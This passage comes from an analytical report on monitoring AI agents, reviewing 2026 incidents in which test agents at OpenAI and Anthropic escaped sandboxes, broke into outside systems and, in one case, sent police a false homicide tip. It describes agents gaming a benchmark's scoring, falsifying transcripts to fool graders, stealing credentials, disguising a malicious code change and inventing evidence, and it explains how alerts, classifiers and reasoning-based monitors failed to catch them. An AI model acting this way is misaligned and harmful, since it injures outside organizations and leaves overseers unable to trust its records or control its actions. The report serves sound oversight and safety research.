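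A quick alert is of little use if nobody stops the agent. Pistillo and colleagues divide the total delay into the time it takes a monitor to raise a flag, a person to look at it, and someone to fix the problem. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of alerts could make the wait much longer. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear. Anthropic could presumably speed up in an emergency, but it would still need a way to pause many runs at once while people worked through the queue.

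## What the incidents of 2026 showed

Between January and July 2026, AI agents in tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of several outside organizations, and another agent sent police a false tip about a murder. The companies later published dates for the harm and its discovery:

| Incident | Harm began | Company found out | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | An alert about something else the agents did |
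| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Gathering transcripts for outside investigators |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | April at the earliest | July 24 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | The company's own test logs |

The delays ranged from nine days to at least six months. None of the break-ins was discovered through an alert about the break-in itself.

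### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they all used the same internal server to download software packages. Every model OpenAI had tested failed the same 198 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used the package server to leave each other messages, and eventually to reach the internet.

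METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored. OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and let the run continue |
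| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet | No response |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
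| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual account activity on the package server | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

On June 27, the monitoring raised an alert, but staff misjudged how serious it was. A port sweep is an attempt to find out which network connections on other machines are open, and intruders often begin with one. The responders learned that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, yet the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They may have assumed the alert was harmless because a cybersecurity test is supposed to involve hacking. Tracing an alert to a test only explains who caused it, so staff also have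 to check whether the test allows what the agents did.

An even earlier warning came around May 26, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.

The agents triggered the July 5 alert by using the package server so heavily that it stopped working. Staff closed the flaws that had given the agents control of the server. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had seen it eight days earlier. The repair therefore blocked one route but didn't address the agents' behavior. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet through another flaw at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

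From July 8 to July 13, the problem was coverage, because OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' sessions on internal coding rather than on research tests. It had also turned off some safeguards in the tests to measure everything the models could do. The agents most likely to attack something were therefore among the least closely watched. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines, so even a daily review could have come too late.

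The July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account. This delay came after detection, so a better monitor would not have shortened it.

The problem was common enough that OpenAI would very probably have noticed it sooner by reading a small random sample of runs. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were 4% of them. If reviewers had read 100 runs at random and recognized the problem 80% of the time, they would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 1,200. In the first few hours, when only about 50 agents had found the board, the chance would have been about 12%.

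### Whether reading the reasoning would have helped

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning traces to training and tests of its most advanced models. OpenAI says its current system, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on July 11, so the page would have come by early July 10, at least nine days before the alert that OpenAI acted on.

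This is plausible because the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach, and their reasoning was often explicit. METR found that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. A monitor reading that reasoning would have had little to infer.

However, OpenAI doesn't report how many false pages the same system would have sent during those weeks. It also says that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behavior in old runs, so the current system may have benefited from knowledge that nobody had in July.

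A page also helps only if staff act on it. On June 27, staff had an alert but let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, they would have had to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false. Whether they had to pause would have depended on what counts as a false alert, because the port sweep was real but staff could name the test that had caused it. The rule would have worked only if staff also had to show that the test permitted the sweep. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

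### Falsified transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so many looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All these cases were small, obvious tests of the method. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some cases and more careful falsification would be harder to spot.

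OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR read transcripts that OpenAI supplied. METR and the monitors may have read different versions of the record. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and it had not agreed to check OpenAI's claims.

Even small falsifications matter, because nearly every monitoring method described so far relies on an accurate record. If an agent can replace a harmful action in its transcript with a harmless one, a monitor that reads the transcript will miss the harmful action, however good the monitor is. Testing the monitor with planted harmful transcripts would not reveal this weakness, because the harm is visible in those transcripts.

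The software that records an agent's actions should therefore run outside the environment where the agent works, under credentials the agent can't obtain. The agent's actions should be able to add entries to the record but never change or delete them.

A company should also keep a second record from a different source, such as the network's connection log. If the log shows a connection to an outside address and the transcript doesn't, someone should find out why. Some mismatches will have harmless causes. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset, so a company would need to log resets too.

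METR checked whether its evidence was complete by comparing two records, the message board and the agents' transcripts. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

Agents that gain enough access could also compromise the second record. The secrets they read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but couldn't rule it out because OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after the agents had gained more control over its systems. Continuously copying records to a separate system would remove most of this doubt.

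### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of METR's transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million, reading all 1,300 would take about 130,000 hours at the rate estimated earlier, or 65 years of full-time work. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research had six days on site, so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

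METR describes the agents as often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check because both the evidence and the analysis were difficult to follow.

The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were investigating. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look innocent. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI reviewer to look at the case, and it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

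METR found no case where its AI reviewers lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. Its message counts and timeline are easier to check against the records than its conclusions about what the agents were trying to do. The 7% figure also came from an automated search of the transcripts.

METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. A company in the same position could at least give some of the reading to another developer's model and require every finding to cite the entries that support it. Using another developer's model might reduce shared biases, though models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes.

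### How Anthropic's first search missed an intrusion

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases, as its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had identified three incidents. In each, Claude was told to find secret information on another machine and that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the internet accessible, and Claude attacked real organizations. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the attack.

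The search had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

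The first search missed the fourth incident because it never examined the transcripts of that incident, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped. Anthropic had tried to select the runs that might have had internet access, but the original mistake was that staff didn't know which runs had it. The wider search started with far more transcripts and looked for the signs in the transcripts themselves. A company can guard against such gaps by comparing the runs it has searched with an independent list, such as its records of computer use.

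The wider search found all four known incidents, which is only mildly reassuring. A search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

Random sampling would have been nearly useless for finding Anthropic's four incidents, which involved only seven runs. Reviewers who read 1% of the 481 million transcripts and recognized the harm 80% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of finding any of the seven. Anthropic's agents worked alone, whereas OpenAI's agents shared a message board and drew each other into the attack, which spread the harm across hundreds of runs.

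Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly the first 1,800 actions attacking a fictional company's system, as its task required. Around action 1,816, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. Within another hundred actions, it had downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account. The target had changed, but the hacking looked much the same as before. A monitor looking for suspicious commands would have flagged many in the first 1,800 actions, even though the task permitted all of them.

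A tripwire that raised an alert on any outside connection would have been more useful. These tests were not supposed to reach the internet, so there would have been few false alarms. Blocking the connection would have been better still, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

In one incident, the harm happened too fast for even a perfect review at the end of the run to prevent it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

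### Replaying Anthropic's monitors on the incidents

Anthropic tested the live classifier from Claude Code's auto mode and part of Anthropic's after-the-fact review to see whether these existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Anthropic did not build auto mode for this kind of incident. It designed the review mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

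| Model | Actions auto mode would have denied | Result of after-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning shown, and about 50% without it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the run, but probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated, which led the after-the-fact monitor to classify its actions as harmless. The same monitor flagged about 50 times as many actions when the reasoning was removed. Auto mode is never given the agent's explanations, which may be why it did so much better on this run.

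The research model's run had the opposite problem. Its actions looked much like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. The after-the-fact monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or their results, and caught the run only because the model noticed the harm and described it. Together, the two runs support the earlier suggestion to use one monitor that sees only the actions and another that sees the full record.

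Anthropic at first trusted Claude's reasoning too much. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. It withdrew this view in September after a series of experiments. In one, it edited the transcript to show more clearly that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In another, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single tool results without the earlier reasoning, and they were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. A monitor could likewise judge important results on their own before reading the agent's interpretation of them.

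The percentages in the table are shares of actions, so they don't directly measure how likely each monitor was to stop the attack. If blocks were independent, Mythos 5 would have reached auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row after about 7 actions on average, and Opus 4.7 after about 11. The research model would have needed about 290 actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks in a session, which leaves a lot of time to do damage. But an agent may change course after a block. In a few trials, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company once blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

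A high percentage can also mean only that a monitor flags hacking of any kind. Anthropic doesn't use auto mode in its cybersecurity tests because it would flag too much. The company also tried classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking, and they flagged each run within its first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. They would presumably flag every harmless run of the same test too, so their alerts would be almost no help in identifying which runs had reached a real target.

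Anthropic reports that its new live monitors for evaluations reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. But it built the monitors after the incidents and tested them on those same incidents, so passing this test is a minimum requirement. Apollo's test of auto mode was more informative because it included attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### The false murder tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer.

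Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

The tip was a single conspicuous act, the easiest of the three shapes of harm to recognize. A person who read the form alongside the web page would probably have seen that the model had made up its evidence. But the tip would not have set off most of the alarms discussed so far, because the model used no stolen password, exploited no flaw, and was visiting live web pages as part of its task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions forbade logging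 in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Simple rules enforcing the first four bans would have let the tip through. Only the ban on destructive submissions might have covered it, and applying that ban requires judging what the form says.

Anthropic also could not rely on the recipient to complain. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, but a company that waits for outsiders to report harm will miss cases the victim doesn't notice.

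The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the four intrusions, so they don't contradict its September search, which ruled out only other incidents of similar or greater severity. They do show how much the result of a search depends on how an incident is defined.

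Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Planted cases could help confirm this, but they would have to include forms that are harmful only because of their content. Even if a monitor caught 100 out of 100 such cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. If a test only needs an agent to practice on web pages, using copies of the pages would avoid the risk altogether.

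### What case reports can prove

A single incident can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The June 27 alert showed that a correct alert can reach the right people without stopping a run, and Mythos 5's run showed that an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor. There may also have been more than the four known intrusions at Anthropic, since no search finds everything.

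The known cases are probably the more visible ones. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server and attacked a company that noticed. Anthropic's wider search was for signs of internet access, so it would have missed harm that stayed inside the company's own systems. None of the incidents involved an agent that gradually stopped asking for approval or secretly did poor work. Such cases may be rare, or these searches may have been unlikely to find them. The delays in the first table may also be shorter than typical, because the incidents that take longest to discover are the least likely to be in it yet.

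Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because a company that has reported no incidents may not have searched for any. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published its own incident. Fewer reported incidents are therefore weak evidence that a company has safer agents or better monitoring.

Hindsight makes monitors look better than they would have been at the time. When a company replays an incident, it already knows which run to examine and what went wrong, and it can adjust the monitor's instructions until the monitor raises an alert. It may also leave out the thousands of ordinary runs that reviewers would have had to consider alongside the incident. A fairer test would fix the monitor's instructions before mixing the incident with 1,000 ordinary runs of the same kind. If the monitor flagged the incident but scored 50 ordinary runs as more suspicious, a team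 able to investigate only ten alerts would have missed it.
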